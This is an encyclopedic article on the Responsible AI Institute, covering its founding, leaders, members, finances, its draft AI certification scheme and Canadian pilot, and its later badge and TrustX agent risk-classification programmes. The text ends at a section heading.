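# The Responsible AI Institute, formerly AI Global: its leaders and its certification work

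## Founders, leaders and members, 2016 to 2026

The Responsible AI Institute (RAI Institute) is a nonprofit organisation in Austin, Texas. It assesses how organisations govern their use of artificial intelligence and runs a membership programme for the people who do that work. The technology entrepreneur Manoj Saxena founded it as AI Global and wanted it to create an independent certification mark for AI systems. By December 2026, however, the institute was stating on its website that it issued "badges, not certifications."

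Suppose a written standard requires a kettle to switch itself off when it boils dry. Checking whether a particular kettle does so is conformity assessment. The manufacturer can do this in its own laboratory, a supermarket chain can do it before placing an order, or a laboratory with no stake in the sale can do it. Certification is narrower and means that an independent body finds that the kettle meets the requirements and formally says so, usually by letting the maker print a mark on the base. Shoppers still have to trust the body that issued the mark, and the maker has normally paid for the test. Accreditation addresses this concern by having a national body examine the certifier and recognise it as competent and impartial. The requirements, scoring rules and procedures that the certifier applies make up a certification scheme. The body that writes and maintains them is the scheme owner,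 which need not be the certifier.

An AI assessment may cover a single system, such as a model that screens loan applications, or an organisation's whole way of managing AI. The institute calls itself both "the standard-setter and the verifier", meaning that it writes the rules and also runs the test, but says it is not a compliance auditor. A company with one of its badges can therefore show customers and regulators the institute's own judgement. The value of that judgement depends a good deal on who runs the institute and who funds it.

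### Founding and renaming

Saxena was the first general manager of IBM's Watson software division, from 2011 to 2014, according to the biography in MultimodalAI's *Manoj Saxena*. Watson was a question-answering system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM then tried to build a business on it. In 2014 he became executive chairman of CognitiveScale, an AI software company, according to *Manoj Saxena* by Champions Speakers, a speakers' agency.

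CognitiveScale was also one of the nonprofit's founders. In an August 2019 release, AI Global (2019) named the University of Texas, the financial services group USAA and CognitiveScale as founders. Three years later, the Responsible AI Institute (2022) added the health insurer Anthem and the Saxena Foundation to the list.

The stated founding year has also changed. AI Global gave 2017 in that first release, and the institute still gave 2017 in November 2022. By October 2023, when the Responsible AI Institute (2023) announced a new executive director, the year had become 2016, which the website now gives. Saxena seems to have kept to 2017, writing in *From Policy to Practice* in 2025 that the institute was founded eight years earlier.

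Tax records suggest that the institute was formed later than 2016 or 2017. Cause IQ's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Institute*, a profile based partly on the nonprofit's filings, gives 2019 as the year of formation. A charity-directory entry with the same title gives May 2020 as the date the Internal Revenue Service ruled on its tax status. Saxena and his partners may have begun working together in 2016 or 2017 and incorporated only in 2019, but that is a guess. The support for the earlier dates comes from the institute, its founder and short profiles that probably repeat what they supplied. The date matters because the institute advertises itself as the "longest-running nonprofit for responsible AI" and speaks of ten years of setting the standard.

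When Ashley Casovan took over as executive director in August 2019, AI Global had three projects under way. The Responsible AI Portal was a library of reports, standards, policies, datasets and software. The Responsible AI Designer was an online assessment that took a development team through problems such as privacy, security and bias. AI Global intended Responsible AI Check to be a certification mark that consumers would use to pick out trustworthy AI services.

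The organisation changed its name in 2021 mainly because of those product names. In the Responsible AI Institute's undated announcement, *What's in a Name?*, Casovan pointed out that the tools already had "Responsible AI" in their titles, so the organisation could now "catch up to our products". It chose the word "Institute" to suit members from government, business, charities and universities. The certification mark was in beta at the time. The new name was in use by 6 May 2021, when the Responsible AI Institute (2021) presented new board members and advisers.

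### Leaders

Saxena has chaired the organisation since at least 2019. Four people have held senior executive posts under him, with three titles among them.

| Leader | Post | Earlier career | Stated task | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manoj Saxena | Founder; chairman by August 2019, executive chairman in 2026 | General manager of IBM Watson, 2011–14 | To "put guardrails around the technology" | Still in post |
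| Ashley Casovan | Executive director from August 2019 | Director of Data and Digital, Government of Canada | To build trusted AI tools and working relationships across sectors | October 2023; kept a seat on the governing board |
| Seth Dobrin | President and board member from November 2022 | IBM's first global chief AI officer | To speed up industry's adoption of certification | Date unclear |
| Var Shankar | Executive director from October 2023 | Lawyer at Cravath, Swaine & Moore; led the institute's policy and delivery team from March 2022 | To spread the use of assessments and tools among leading organisations | May 2024 |
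| Jeff Easley | General manager from May 2024 | Goldman Sachs, USAA and PwC | To give members value through assessments, benchmarks and certification | Unclear whether he still serves |

Casovan was executive director for a little over four years. AI Global credited her with leading development of the first national government policy on AI while she worked in Ottawa. Most of the institute's certification work dates from her time.

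Dobrin joined Casovan's team rather than replacing her. He had joined the institute's advisory board in 2021, while he was still at IBM. His job was to learn what companies needed and get them to adopt certification. He said he wanted the institute's assessments and certification to become the "de facto standard".

It is hard to establish how long Dobrin stayed. The institute's tax return for the year to August 2023, as republished by Siviq, lists Saxena as president but does not list Dobrin, although he was appointed during that year. This suggests that his title was not a formal office of the corporation. But the return is a poor guide to who was in charge. The institute reported six voting board members but named only three officers, and it itemised only $42,720 of the $374,312 it reported in pay to officers, directors and key employees. Dobrin may simply have been omitted. The October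 2023 announcement of Shankar's appointment does not mention him either, so he may have left by then.

Shankar held the top executive post for seven months. He had trained as a lawyer and co-written a course on AI ethics for Kaggle, Google's online community for data scientists. He was already running the institute's assessment team when he took the post. In May 2024 the Responsible AI Institute (2024) thanked him as its "outgoing executive director" and gave no reason for the change. In the same release it appointed Easley as general manager.

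Easley had spent his career on products and on governance, risk and compliance systems at large financial and professional services firms, whereas Casovan had worked in government and Shankar in law and policy. His responsibilities included the Responsible AI Hub, the institute's online portal for members. Hadassah Drukarch became director of policy and delivery when Easley took his position.

In 2024 the Responsible AI Institute also hired two policy analysts and a head of growth, Steve Lewis, who had built partnerships for Northeastern University's computer science college. That autumn the institute described his job as winning and keeping members and generating demand. Nicole McCaffrey, until then head of marketing, also took on business strategy that year.

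It is unclear who runs daily operations now. The institute's 2026 releases and London Tech Week's *Manoj Saxena* call Saxena executive chairman, while AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026), a trade-press ranking of AI associations from May, calls him chief executive. The ranking gives the same few facts for every entry and may well list the most senior person as "CEO", so it is weak evidence that he formally took the job. However, an executive chairman normally takes part in management, and Saxena is the only leader whose role spans the whole period.

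### The governing board and the advisers

The institute has kept a small governing board and a much larger group of advisers, and its releases do not always clearly separate the two. The headline of the May 2021 announcement was about governing board members, but only one of the nine people in it, Miriam Vogel, joined the executive board. Vogel, a former White House adviser and Justice Department official, ran EqualAI, a nonprofit that works on bias in AI. Five others joined the advisory board, including Dobrin, Suraj Madnani of American Express, Cathy Cobey of the accounting firm EY and Alex Benay of Microsoft. The remaining three, including Julia Stoyanovich of New York University, had the title of "expert".

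Vogel was later appointed chair of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US president, while she was on the institute's board, the institute reported in *RAI Institute's Governance Board Member Miriam Vogel Appointed as Chair of NAIAC*. The appointment gave the board a member with standing in Washington, though the committee had no connection with the institute's assessments.

The institute reported five voting board members, four of them independent, in its tax return for the year to August 2022, which Siviq also republishes. A year later it reported six, four of them independent. On this form, "independent" means roughly that the member takes no significant pay from the organisation and has no reportable business dealings with it.

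Three more people joined the governing board in autumn 2026: Avivah Litan, Cameron Davies and Suraj Srinivasan, a professor at Harvard Business School. The news list beneath the Responsible AI Institute's article *Setting the Rules of the Road for Autonomous Finance* places the announcement between items dated 8 September and 22 October. The institute presented them as people for "the Agentic AI Era". Agentic AI systems plan and take actions, such as making payments, as well as giving answers. Litan had been a vice president and distinguished analyst at the research firm Gartner, according to *RAISE 2026*, the programme for the institute's annual event. Davies is probably the Cameron Davies who joined AI Global's advisers in 2019, when he ran decision sciences at NBCUniversal.

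### Members

Anthem and American Express often appear in accounts of the institute's early supporters. Anthem's chief digital officer, Rajeev Ronanki, became an adviser in 2019, and the institute later counted the company among its founders. American Express had an executive on the advisory board from 2021. An adviser's employer is not necessarily a corporate member, and neither connection shows that the company paid dues or submitted an AI system for assessment.

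Named corporate members are easier to find from 2023 onwards. In October 2023 the Responsible AI Institute listed Amazon Web Services, Boston Consulting Group (BCG), the Canadian bank ATB Financial and the restaurant company Yum! Brands. The chemicals maker Dow, the accounting firm KPMG and the compliance-software company OneTrust joined while Shankar was executive director, according to Jotup's *Responsible AI Institute Announces New Members, Launches Responsible AI Hub*. VFS Global and Further joined in the second quarter of 2024, and the bank Ally, the outsourcing company Genpact and the law firm Kennedys in the third. The chipmaker AMD now has a testimonial on the institute's website and holds one of its badges. The newest member is Alterra Labs, which joined on 4 November 2026 and entered a working group on AI in health care.

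Individuals can join the Responsible AI Institute for free through the Responsible AI Hub, while companies pay for a tier that depends on their needs. The institute expanded the tiers in April 2025, when it introduced a new system of badges. Corporate members get a place in its working groups, along with frameworks, playbooks and benchmarks that it does not give to outsiders. They can also write research and present webinars with the institute, which it advertises as visibility that a company's own channels "cannot buy".

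Members also get access to verification. The institute says the full library and independent verification both "run through membership", so an organisation that wants a badge ordinarily becomes a dues-paying member of the body that will assess it. Organisations normally pay for their own certification, and this does not make an assessment worthless. But it is why accreditation exists, and an institute that sets its own standard needs some equivalent check if outsiders are to rely on its badges. The institute answers that it has no vendor agenda and no consulting practice, but its members include Amazon Web Services and AMD, which sell AI technology, OneTrust, which sells compliance software, and KPMG and BCG, which sell advice.

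The size of the Responsible AI Institute's membership is uncertain. In a release about a new adviser, which ran in the trade press in June 2025 as *The Responsible AI Institute Appoints Global Advisor*, the institute claimed "over 34,000 members and collaborators". Eighteen months later, its website listed 3,200 members in more than 50 countries. The institute defined "collaborators" in neither place, but the word might include newsletter readers, event guests or social media followers. That could explain most of the gap, so the two numbers are not evidence that membership collapsed. The lower number is the better guide to membership, but it does not separate companies from individuals with free accounts. Paying members are probably a small part of it.

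### Revenue and Saxena's companies

The tax filings give a firmer picture of the institute's size. Its financial year ends in August.

| Year to August | Revenue | Membership dues | Service contracts | Spending | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $207,834 | – | – | – | – |
| 2021 | $614,110 | – | – | $420,906 | $189,748 |
| 2022 | $1,163,338 | $325,350 | $836,623 | $1,341,936 | $14,092 |
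| 2023 | $1,137,119 | $911,570 | $133,471 | $1,078,043 | $77,207 |
| 2024 | about $1.7 million | – | – | – | about $253,000 |

The figures for 2024 come from Lucidodata's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Institute*, which labels that year 2023 because it began in 2023. AI Magazine gives $1.74 million for 2024 and cites ProPublica, the news organisation that publishes nonprofits' tax returns.

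The institute is small, with 11 employees reported in the 2023 return. A year earlier it had nearly run out of money, spending $178,598 more than it took in and finishing with about $14,000 in assets. Casovan, who worked from Ottawa as a contractor, was by far its largest single cost in that return, at $250,909.

Dues rose from 28% of revenue in 2022 to 80% in 2023, which suggests a shift from paid projects to membership, though some of the rise may be due to bookkeeping. Dues and service contracts together came to $1.16 million in 2022 and $1.05 million in 2023, so the institute may have recorded the same customers' payments under a different heading. Nearly all its income came from organisations buying memberships or services. Donations were minor. Cause IQ records grants of $90,000 from the Ayco Charitable Foundation and $10,958 from the Saxena Foundation.

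Saxena drew no pay from the institute in either return and reported working 20 hours a week for it in the later one. By then he had another company, Trustwise, which sells software meant to make generative AI systems safer and cheaper to run. According to Champions Speakers, he became its founder, chief executive and chairman in 2022. In the year to August 2023 the institute paid Trustwise $14,400 for programme services, a little over 1% of its spending, and disclosed the payment as a transaction with an interested party. It also disclosed that its secretary and operations director was Saxena's executive assistant and worked for several organisations he owned. Matthew Martin, a cybersecurity consultant appointed as an adviser to the institute in 2025, also holds an advisory position at Trustwise.

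The sums are small, and the institute reported that it had a conflict-of-interest policy and regularly monitored compliance with it. It also reported that no independent accountant had audited or reviewed its financial statements for either year. The overlap of interests matters more than the money, because Saxena leads a body that judges whether companies control their AI properly, and he founded a company that sells them tools for doing so.

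## The certification scheme and its trials, 2020 to 2024

At the end of 2020, AI Global formed a working group to build its certification mark with the World Economic Forum and the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a University of Toronto centre that studies technology and society. The partners wanted a certification programme that would be recognised worldwide, and they scheduled an online kick-off for 9 December, according to AI Global's *Independent Certification Working Group Launched for Advancing Ethical and Responsible AI*.

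The Schwartz Reisman Institute expected the project to take 12 to 18 months. Experts would use existing research to set the requirements, design a way for an accreditation body to validate the programme and for independent auditors to apply it, and then test it in several sectors. Gillian Hadfield, Schwartz Reisman's director, said the aim was to create "the first third-party accredited certification for AI systems".

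The Standards Council of Canada (SCC), the country's national accreditation body, was already working on the same problem. From October 2020 to March 2021, it had an $80,000 project with the federal innovation department, part of a three-phase plan described in the SCC's *Using Conformity Assessment to Test AI*.

In 2021 AI Global announced its new name and the launch of a beta version of the certification. It said that more than 200 experts in policy, law, auditing, data science and business had helped over two years to put into practice the five AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. That figure may include people who only attended a workshop. The institute credited American Express, Anthem, Deloitte, EY and Saxena's company CognitiveScale, among others, with designing and piloting the beta. It promised to make the certification generally available later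 that year, but the scheme was still a draft in mid-2022.

### How the scheme scored an AI system

The institute published the details of its certification scheme in June 2022, in three documents that it presented in *Announcing the Release of Our Whitepaper, Certification Guidebook, and Scheme Sample*. The most concrete is the *Responsible AI Certification Program Scheme Document (Sample)* (2022), a draft from May and June. It contains eight of the scheme's 89 scored questions, in a version for AI used in human resources.

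To write the questions, staff reviewed laws, standards and guidance from 18 countries and the European Union. They tried a first version on three organisations in different industries, all of which asked to remain anonymous. For the scoring, they studied older certification programmes, including Fairtrade and the LEED label for green buildings. The Responsible AI Institute (2022) sorted the questions into six dimensions in *The Responsible AI Certification Program Guidebook*.

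| Dimension | What the auditor examines | A question from the sample, shortened | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| System operations | Purpose, human involvement and data | How much human support does the system have? | 0, 1, 3 or 5 |
| Explainability and interpretability | Whether people learn that AI was involved, why it reached a result and how to appeal | Can people find out the reasons for an outcome? | 0 or 3 |
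| Accountability | Oversight by the organisation and the development team | Has the team reviewed the risks and acted on them? | 0 or 5 |
| Consumer protection | Openness, possible harm and privacy | Does the organisation tell people how it uses their data? | 0 or 3 |
| Bias and fairness | Effects of bias, staff training and testing | Does anyone on the team know employment discrimination law? | 0 or 3 |
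| Robustness | Changing data, testing and contingency plans | Which safeguards exist for extreme cases? | 3 for each safeguard |

An applicant had to hand over a set of documents about its AI system before it could continue. A few filtering questions about the industry and the type of system then determined which scored questions applied. The auditor asked the applicant those questions and asked for written evidence for every answer.

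The auditor then added up the points in each dimension and divided the sum by the points available. A system needed at least 50% in every dimension to pass. If it passed, its total across all six dimensions set its level: Certified from 50%, Silver from 60%, Gold from 70% and Platinum from 80%. Bonus questions for exceptional practice counted only if the system had already passed.

The question about human support offers five answers. Full human support for all aspects of the system earns 5 points, and some support for all aspects earns 3. Some support for most aspects and no support for most aspects each earn 1, and no human support at all earns 0. For example, a company might use software to shortlist job applicants and have recruiters check part of its work at every stage. The company chooses "some human support for all aspects" and submits documentation showing where the recruiters step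 in. If the auditor accepts the evidence, the system gets 3 points out of 5.

The sample's one other question on system operations is about who provides the system and whether it can be modified. A third-party system earns 3 points if it can be modified and 0 if it cannot. With a modifiable product, the company would have 6 of the 10 points on the two questions, or 60%. With a fixed product, it would have 3 points, or 30%, and would need to make up the difference elsewhere in that dimension.

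A system that failed one dimension could not be certified, however high its total. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the six dimensions carried 100 points, and a system scored 90 in five of them but only 40 in bias and fairness. Its total would be 490 out of 600, or about 82%, which is in the Platinum range, but it would get no certificate under the 50% rule.

The rules were weaker within a dimension. Bias and fairness, for example, covered the effects of bias, staff training and testing, but the published rules set no minimum for any of them. Depending on how many points each carried, a system could score zero on bias testing and still pass by earning enough on the other two. No single question was compulsory either. The institute called the question about reviewing risks essential, but a system with a "no" lost five points and could still be certified.

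The eight sample questions ask whether a safeguard, a policy or an expert exists. None sets a maximum error rate or a limit on how differently a system may treat two groups of people. The auditor could award points at discretion when an applicant wrote in its own answer, so two auditors might well have scored the same system differently. But the pass mark was stricter than the scoring labels suggest. "Satisfactory" was worth 1 point out of 5, so a system rated satisfactory on every five-point question would have earned only 20% of the available points on those questions.

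Certificates were to last a year. At renewal, a new score replaced the old one, and a system that fell below the pass mark lost its certificate for at least six months. A system's certificate was also suspended if a government regulator found that the system was linked to illegal or harmful activity. Companies could put the logo on their websites only with a note naming the certified system and explaining that the certificate did not cover their other AI.

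### Who would certify, and who would check the certifier

The institute planned to own the scheme without issuing the certificates. It would write and update the questions, and an outside firm such as EY would apply them and certify the system. A national body such as the SCC would accredit that firm. In a 2022 post about its Canadian pilot, the institute said "an accredited third-party auditor" would conduct the audit and decide the result.

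According to the Cybersecurity Law Report (2023), a trade publication, once the SCC had approved the scheme, firms that met ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, could license it and certify their clients. A company could also use the questions to evaluate itself, or ask the institute or one of its partners for an outside review, but neither route led to the formal mark.

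This division would have largely solved the problem of the institute judging organisations whose dues support it, but it left the institute with considerable influence. Under the guidebook, the institute itself would train and "accredit" auditors, which is different from accreditation by a national body. It would also make the final decision when an applicant and an auditor could not settle a dispute.

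*The Responsible AI Certification Program White Paper*, published by the Responsible AI Institute in June 2022, reported that the SCC was formally reviewing the institute's scheme for automated lending and that the SCC and the national bodies of the United States and the United Kingdom would then review it jointly. The post about the pilot, from around the same time, implies that the joint review had already shaped the scheme. The white paper is more specific about the order of events and is probably right. There appears to be no public record that the joint review took place.

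### The Canadian pilot

The Responsible AI Institute announced the pilot with the Standards Council of Canada (SCC) on 26 May 2022. ATB Financial, an Alberta-based bank with nearly 800,000 clients, took part. The fullest account is the SCC's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report*, published in September 2024. The SCC wanted to learn how certification would affect assessors, scheme owners and companies that use AI. It carried out two separate assessments with its partners, which accounts of the pilot have sometimes confused.

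EY assessed ATB as an organisation, using a draft of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems (the policies and processes an organisation uses to handle AI). ATB first completed the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a Canadian government tool that scores an algorithm's risks and the measures that reduce them. EY then turned the draft standard into specific controls and compared them with the bank's practices. ATB repeated the government assessment afterwards, and its score for reducing risk went up.

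The SCC saw a "potential link" here between the standard and better handling of AI risk. The result supports little more than that, because the pilot covered one bank and had no comparison group. EY also helped the bank work towards compliance while assessing it, which the SCC noted a certifier would not normally do. EY's advice may therefore have contributed as much to the improvement as the standard did.

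The other assessment tested the institute's own scheme. ATB chose a recommender system for it because the system affected customers directly and could raise ethical and reputational problems. The Responsible AI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI* identifies the system as Next Best Conversation, which suggests topics for bank staff to raise with customers.

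The institute's staff adapted the questions to this use, collected ATB's answers and documents, and scored them. Fairly AI, a company that sells AI compliance software, helped test controls that needed more expertise. The Standards Council of Canada recorded that the institute had no formal auditor and relied on the knowledge of its own team and advisers. The institute, which owned the scheme, therefore did the job that its plan reserved for an independent certifier.

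The April 2023 article in the Cybersecurity Law Report instead describes EY using the institute's scheme to assess ATB's automated lending. The SCC's account is better evidence, because the SCC ran the pilot and wrote after it had finished. EY assessed the management system, and the institute assessed the recommender. The article's mistake is understandable, because the institute had submitted a lending scheme to the SCC in 2022, and its partnerships director, Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac, did not correct the reporter who asked her about the "automated lending certification pilot". The partners may have planned to assess a lending system and changed their minds, but there is no sign that they assessed one.

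After the trial, the institute removed or altered about five of the scheme's roughly 100 questions. Some questions did not fit a system that the participants classed as low in both risk and autonomy, so the institute adjusted the scores it required. That was sensible for a tool that only makes suggestions to staff, but such a tool was a fairly easy test of the scheme. The trial did not show how well the scheme would work for software that refuses loans or rejects job applicants.

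Other lessons concerned AI certification in general. EY and ATB struggled most to establish whether the bank's list of its AI models was complete, since suppliers' products and ordinary business software also contain AI. They found that words such as "organization" and "bias" could be read in several ways. ATB had trouble distinguishing the requirements for the organisation from those for the system. EY's work also raised the concern that accounting firms' professional codes of conduct might hinder certification work.

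The assessment's independence was also limited because the institute was scoring one of its own members, ATB, which had built up its responsible AI practice with the institute's support. According to the SCC, the institute could not coach ATB during the pilot, which lessens the concern.

### Approval and certificates

The Standards Council of Canada (SCC) seemed likely to approve the scheme by summer 2023, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report, but there appears to be no public record that it did. In September 2024 the SCC still called the scheme a draft, and its report on the pilot contains lessons but no decision on approval. For its next step, the SCC chose a full accreditation programme for firms that certify AI management systems.

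That programme went ahead. Sartoretto (2025) reported in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* that by September 2025 the SCC had accredited MHM Advisory as its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001. Sartoretto, who works for the SCC, described both halves of the pilot without mentioning the institute's scheme. It seems unlikely that the SCC approved the scheme without publicity, because the institute had sought approval since 2022 and had good reason to announce it.

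The institute's marketing claimed more than this record supported. In April 2024 the institute advertised "The First Independent, Accredited Certification Program for Responsible AI" on its web page *Accelerating Your Responsible AI Journey*. "Accredited" could charitably be read as referring to the auditors that the institute hoped would deliver the programme, but a company would more likely have concluded that an accreditation body had already approved the programme.

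The Responsible AI Institute reported that ATB's AI system, Next Best Conversation, had earned a "provisional RAI Institute certification", but gave no score or level. The 2022 guidebook has no provisional level. The institute's web page also stated that an independent, accredited audit was the only route to certification, and the system had not been through one. The provisional certification is best understood as a favourable assessment by the institute. There appears to be no public record of any other system being certified under the scheme, or of an accredited firm using it to issue a certificate.

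### The working group's own conditions

In April 2024, more than three years after its launch, the working group published its conclusions in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification*. The group said that the certifier must be independent, and it listed what else certification would need to work.

The working group's conditions are a useful standard for judging the institute's scheme, and they are unlikely to be biased against it. Casovan, the institute's former executive director, and Shankar, who held the post at the time, both contributed. Craig Shank, who chaired the working group, had also chaired the council that reviewed the scheme. The scheme still met few of the conditions in full.

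| Condition | The institute's scheme by 2024 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear requirements and a clear audit process | Written scoring rules and evidence requirements, with eight sample questions published | Largely |
| An independent body gives the certificate | The institute scored the only publicly named system itself | No |
| An accreditation body checks the certifier | No public record of an accredited firm using the scheme | No |
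| Governments set the objectives | The scheme drew on OECD principles and government guidance, but no government had adopted it | Partly |
| Certification covers both the product and the management system | The pilot assessed both at one bank, separately | Partly |
| Buyers ask for certified systems | Companies showed interest, but there is no public record of regular sales | Not shown |

Some of these failures were largely outside the institute's control. The Schwartz Reisman Institute report puts much of the responsibility on governments, which could favour certified systems when they buy AI or require certification for risky uses. Certifiers will not pay for training and audit tools until they expect customers. The group described the market as "almost ready but not running yet".

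In April 2023 Lefaivre Škopac told the Cybersecurity Law Report that demand for the institute's work had exceeded its capacity since the start of the year, and that it had run dozens of assessment workshops. It had five full-time staff at the time. But the workshops advised companies on their weaknesses, and companies that want such advice may have little use for a certificate that no regulator or customer requires.

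The pilot came closest to the working group's recommendations in assessing a product and a management system together. Certifying the management system alone shows that a bank has sensible procedures for AI, but not that a particular lending model is fair. A certificate for only the model may not account for changes staff make to it the following month. The SCC drew a similar lesson. Sartoretto wrote that ISO/IEC 42001 is deliberately general and that, in higher-risk settings, certifiers should pair it with schemes for particular sectors or uses that contain testable criteria. The institute had set out to write such schemes for lending, hiring and health care.

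## From certification to badges, 2025 and 2026

On 19 February 2025, five months after the Standards Council of Canada published its report on the pilot, the institute announced that it was moving from policy work to practical tools, verification and badges. The change followed a six-month review of its operations and strategy. The announcement did not mention the certification scheme, and there appears to be no public statement that the institute had dropped it.

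The main reason the institute gave was the spread of agentic AI. It cited a survey by the software company LangChain in which 51% of companies had deployed AI agents and "another 78%" planned to do so soon. (The groups must overlap, since the shares add up to 129%.) The institute also believed that companies were adopting AI out of fear of missing out while governments were loosening their rules. Easley said members needed risk management tools, independent verification and benchmarks as well as policy recommendations. The difficulty of getting a certification scheme approved probably played a part too, although it was not among these reasons. The institute had been seeking approval for more than two years.

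The institute promised to release six AI agents in phases from March 2025. The Watchtower Agent would monitor a company's AI systems for security weaknesses and compliance gaps, and the Corporate AI Policy Copilot would help write its policies. Two "eVerification" products would measure the carbon footprint of AI and the full cost of an AI investment. A "purple teaming" agent would attack AI systems and test their defences. The sixth, Premium Research, was access to reports and analysis, though the institute called it an agent.

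Few of the six appear in the public record. The checks on cost and carbon seem to have become badges. The Responsible AI Institute's *How a Big Four Bank Strengthened GenAI Trust, Efficiency, and Sustainability* describes an unnamed British bank that earned three credentials for a generative AI system, apparently one each for governance, cost and sustainability. Members also get research. There appears to be no public record of a company using the Watchtower Agent, the policy copilot or the purple-teaming agent, and none of them appeared on the institute's home page in December 2026.

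### RAISE Pathways

The badges are part of RAISE Pathways, a programme the Responsible AI Institute (2025) introduced on 6 February, two weeks before the change of strategy. It started with a free assessment that sorted companies into four tiers of maturity, from "Explorer" to "Transformer". On 22 April the Responsible AI Institute (2025) launched an expanded version with five levels and opened the badges in a limited beta.

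Each badge is specific to a type of AI (machine learning, generative or agentic) and an area of risk, such as security, cost and sustainability, regulatory compliance, or the effects on workers and vulnerable groups. The institute takes its criteria from a library of controls, which are specific safeguards an assessor can look for, such as a record of every change to a model. In April 2025 the library held more than 1,100 controls, mapped to 17 standards and guidelines. By December 2026 it held more than 1,700. Assessors review both the AI system and the organisation that runs it.

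The Responsible AI Institute's *Verification Badges* describes how an organisation earned a badge as of August 2026. The organisation assessed its own maturity with the institute's tools, applied the institute's framework, completed training and then underwent "independent verification", which the institute carried out itself. Successful organisations joined a public registry. If an organisation no longer met the institute's standards, the institute could withdraw its badge after giving it a chance to fix the problem.

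Less information is public about these badges than about the abandoned certification scheme. In 2022 the institute published a pass mark, sample questions and a one-year term for certificates. It does not appear to have published the controls behind each badge, the evidence a company must supply or the score it needs. A badge lasts as long as the company's agreement specifies.

### Classifying a payment agent with TrustX

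RAISE Pathways mainly covers an organisation's governance, while TrustX examines individual AI agents. The Responsible AI Institute's *From AI Ambition to AI Assurance* sets out four steps: classify the agent's risk, choose controls to match, check the evidence that the controls work, and issue a badge. In August 2026 the institute limited TrustX to its "Large Enterprise" and "Strategic Partner" membership tiers.

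The first step is the best documented. Liu, Saxena and Asthana, who all work for the institute, published the scoring rules in July 2026 in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*. An assessor gives the agent 1, 2 or 3 points on each of twelve dimensions, which the institute groups into four categories.

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent matches each invoice to an order and sends the money without prior approval, while an accountant watches and can stop it. It works across the company's purchasing and accounting systems, keeps the current batch of invoices in memory and handles confidential data. The bank can recall some payments but not all. The table shows this agent's scores under the published rules, next to the scores Liu and colleagues gave their own example of a transaction agent.

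| Category | Dimension | What earns 3 points | Invoice agent | Example by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and decision power | Autonomy | No real-time human oversight | 2 | 2 |
| | Decision scope | Decisions for the whole enterprise | 1 | 1 |
| | Temporal coupling | Continuous feedback loops | 2 | 1 |
| Action authority and reach | Action authority | Full power to execute transactions | 3 | 1 |
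| | System reach | Access to other domains or third parties' systems | 2 | 1 |
| | Blast radius | Harm across the enterprise or to the public | 2 | 1 |
| Persistence and control | Persistence | Long-term memory | 2 | 2 |
| | Reversibility | Irreversible or cascading actions | 2 | 1 |
| | Control authority | Command of a fleet of agents | 1 | 1 |
| Data authority and confidentiality | Data sensitivity | Regulated data or the company's most valuable data | 2 | 2 |
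| | Aggregation risk | Combining data across sessions or inferring new facts | 1 | 1 |
| | Data egress paths | Several tools or external routes by which data can leave | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | | 22 | 15 |

An agent is in the High tier if it scores a 3 on anything. It is also High if it has full autonomy on a separate five-level scale, meaning that a person can only watch. Otherwise, an agent whose highest score is 2 is Medium, and one that scores 1 on everything is Low. The invoice agent is High only because it can send money.

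Liu and colleagues put their own transaction agent in the Medium tier. They describe such agents as executing purchases and payments, yet they gave theirs 1 point for action authority, the score for a "read-only or advisory" system. Their rules give 3 points for full authority to execute transactions, which would bring the total to 17 and put the agent in the High tier. They may have had in mind an agent with much narrower powers, but the score looks like a mistake. They acknowledge that users may interpret the rules differently, and this example suggests that the problem is serious, since payments are the first use the institute's finance programme is working on.

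The rules also include an average score, which has no effect on the result, although Liu and colleagues say it helps to separate Low from Medium. An average of 1.5 or more makes an agent at least Medium, but an agent can reach that average only by scoring 2 or 3 on at least one dimension, which already makes it Medium or High. The tier is therefore the highest score on any dimension, apart from the adjustments for the separate autonomy scale.

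This makes the classification cautious but coarse. Of the seven typical agents that Liu and colleagues scored, four were High, three were Medium and none was Low. An assistant that answers questions about internal documents was Medium, because it remembers the session and may see confidential files. A tool that only advises people was High if it read regulated data, the same tier as a fully autonomous agent. Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property. That rule is reasonable for deciding whether an agent needs strict controls, but it does little to help a bank with 50 High agents decide which to examine first.

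### Controls and evidence

Controls become stricter with each tier. Low-tier agents need measures such as documentation, basic human oversight and logs. For Medium-tier agents, Liu and colleagues recommend limits on behaviour, closer monitoring and a kill switch for immediate shutdown. High-tier agents need measures such as continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and third-party validation, and the company's board may have to approve the agent before it is used. An agent that handles personal data or processes payments can need further controls without changing tier.

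An agent's tier can also change after approval. In *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services*, Rhea Saxena, the institute's technical and product lead, describes payment agents that at first flagged anomalies for a person to act on. Because the agents were reliable, their operators relaxed the approval steps, raised the limits and connected new systems, until the agents had far more power than anyone had approved. Saxena bases the account on conversations with unnamed banks and payment networks.

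The invoice agent, for example, would probably score 2 for action authority and be rated Medium if it only drafted payments for the accountant to send. Removing the accountant's approval would immediately make it High. TrustX therefore requires a new classification whenever an agent's authority or its access to tools or data changes materially. According to the Responsible AI Institute's *Why Is Agent Risk Classification So Important?*, companies should decide what counts as a material change before anyone is under pressure to argue that nothing has changed.

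The company receives a report that lists the tier, the dimensions that determined it and the recommended controls. The report helps a bank's risk committee see what it is approving, but is not evidence that the kill switch works. That evidence has to come from the third step, in which the institute checks the controls and compiles its findings in a dossier. No dossier for a real agent appears to be public.

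The institute's website tells customers of the resulting badge, "Your regulator recognizes it," but no regulator appears to have publicly confirmed this. The same web page lists six frameworks that it says "require" documented AI governance, but Liu and colleagues describe the guidance in four of them as largely voluntary. They also point out that a fifth, the US Federal Reserve's guidance on financial models, does not cover generative or agentic AI.

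### Health, finance and the Assurance Lab

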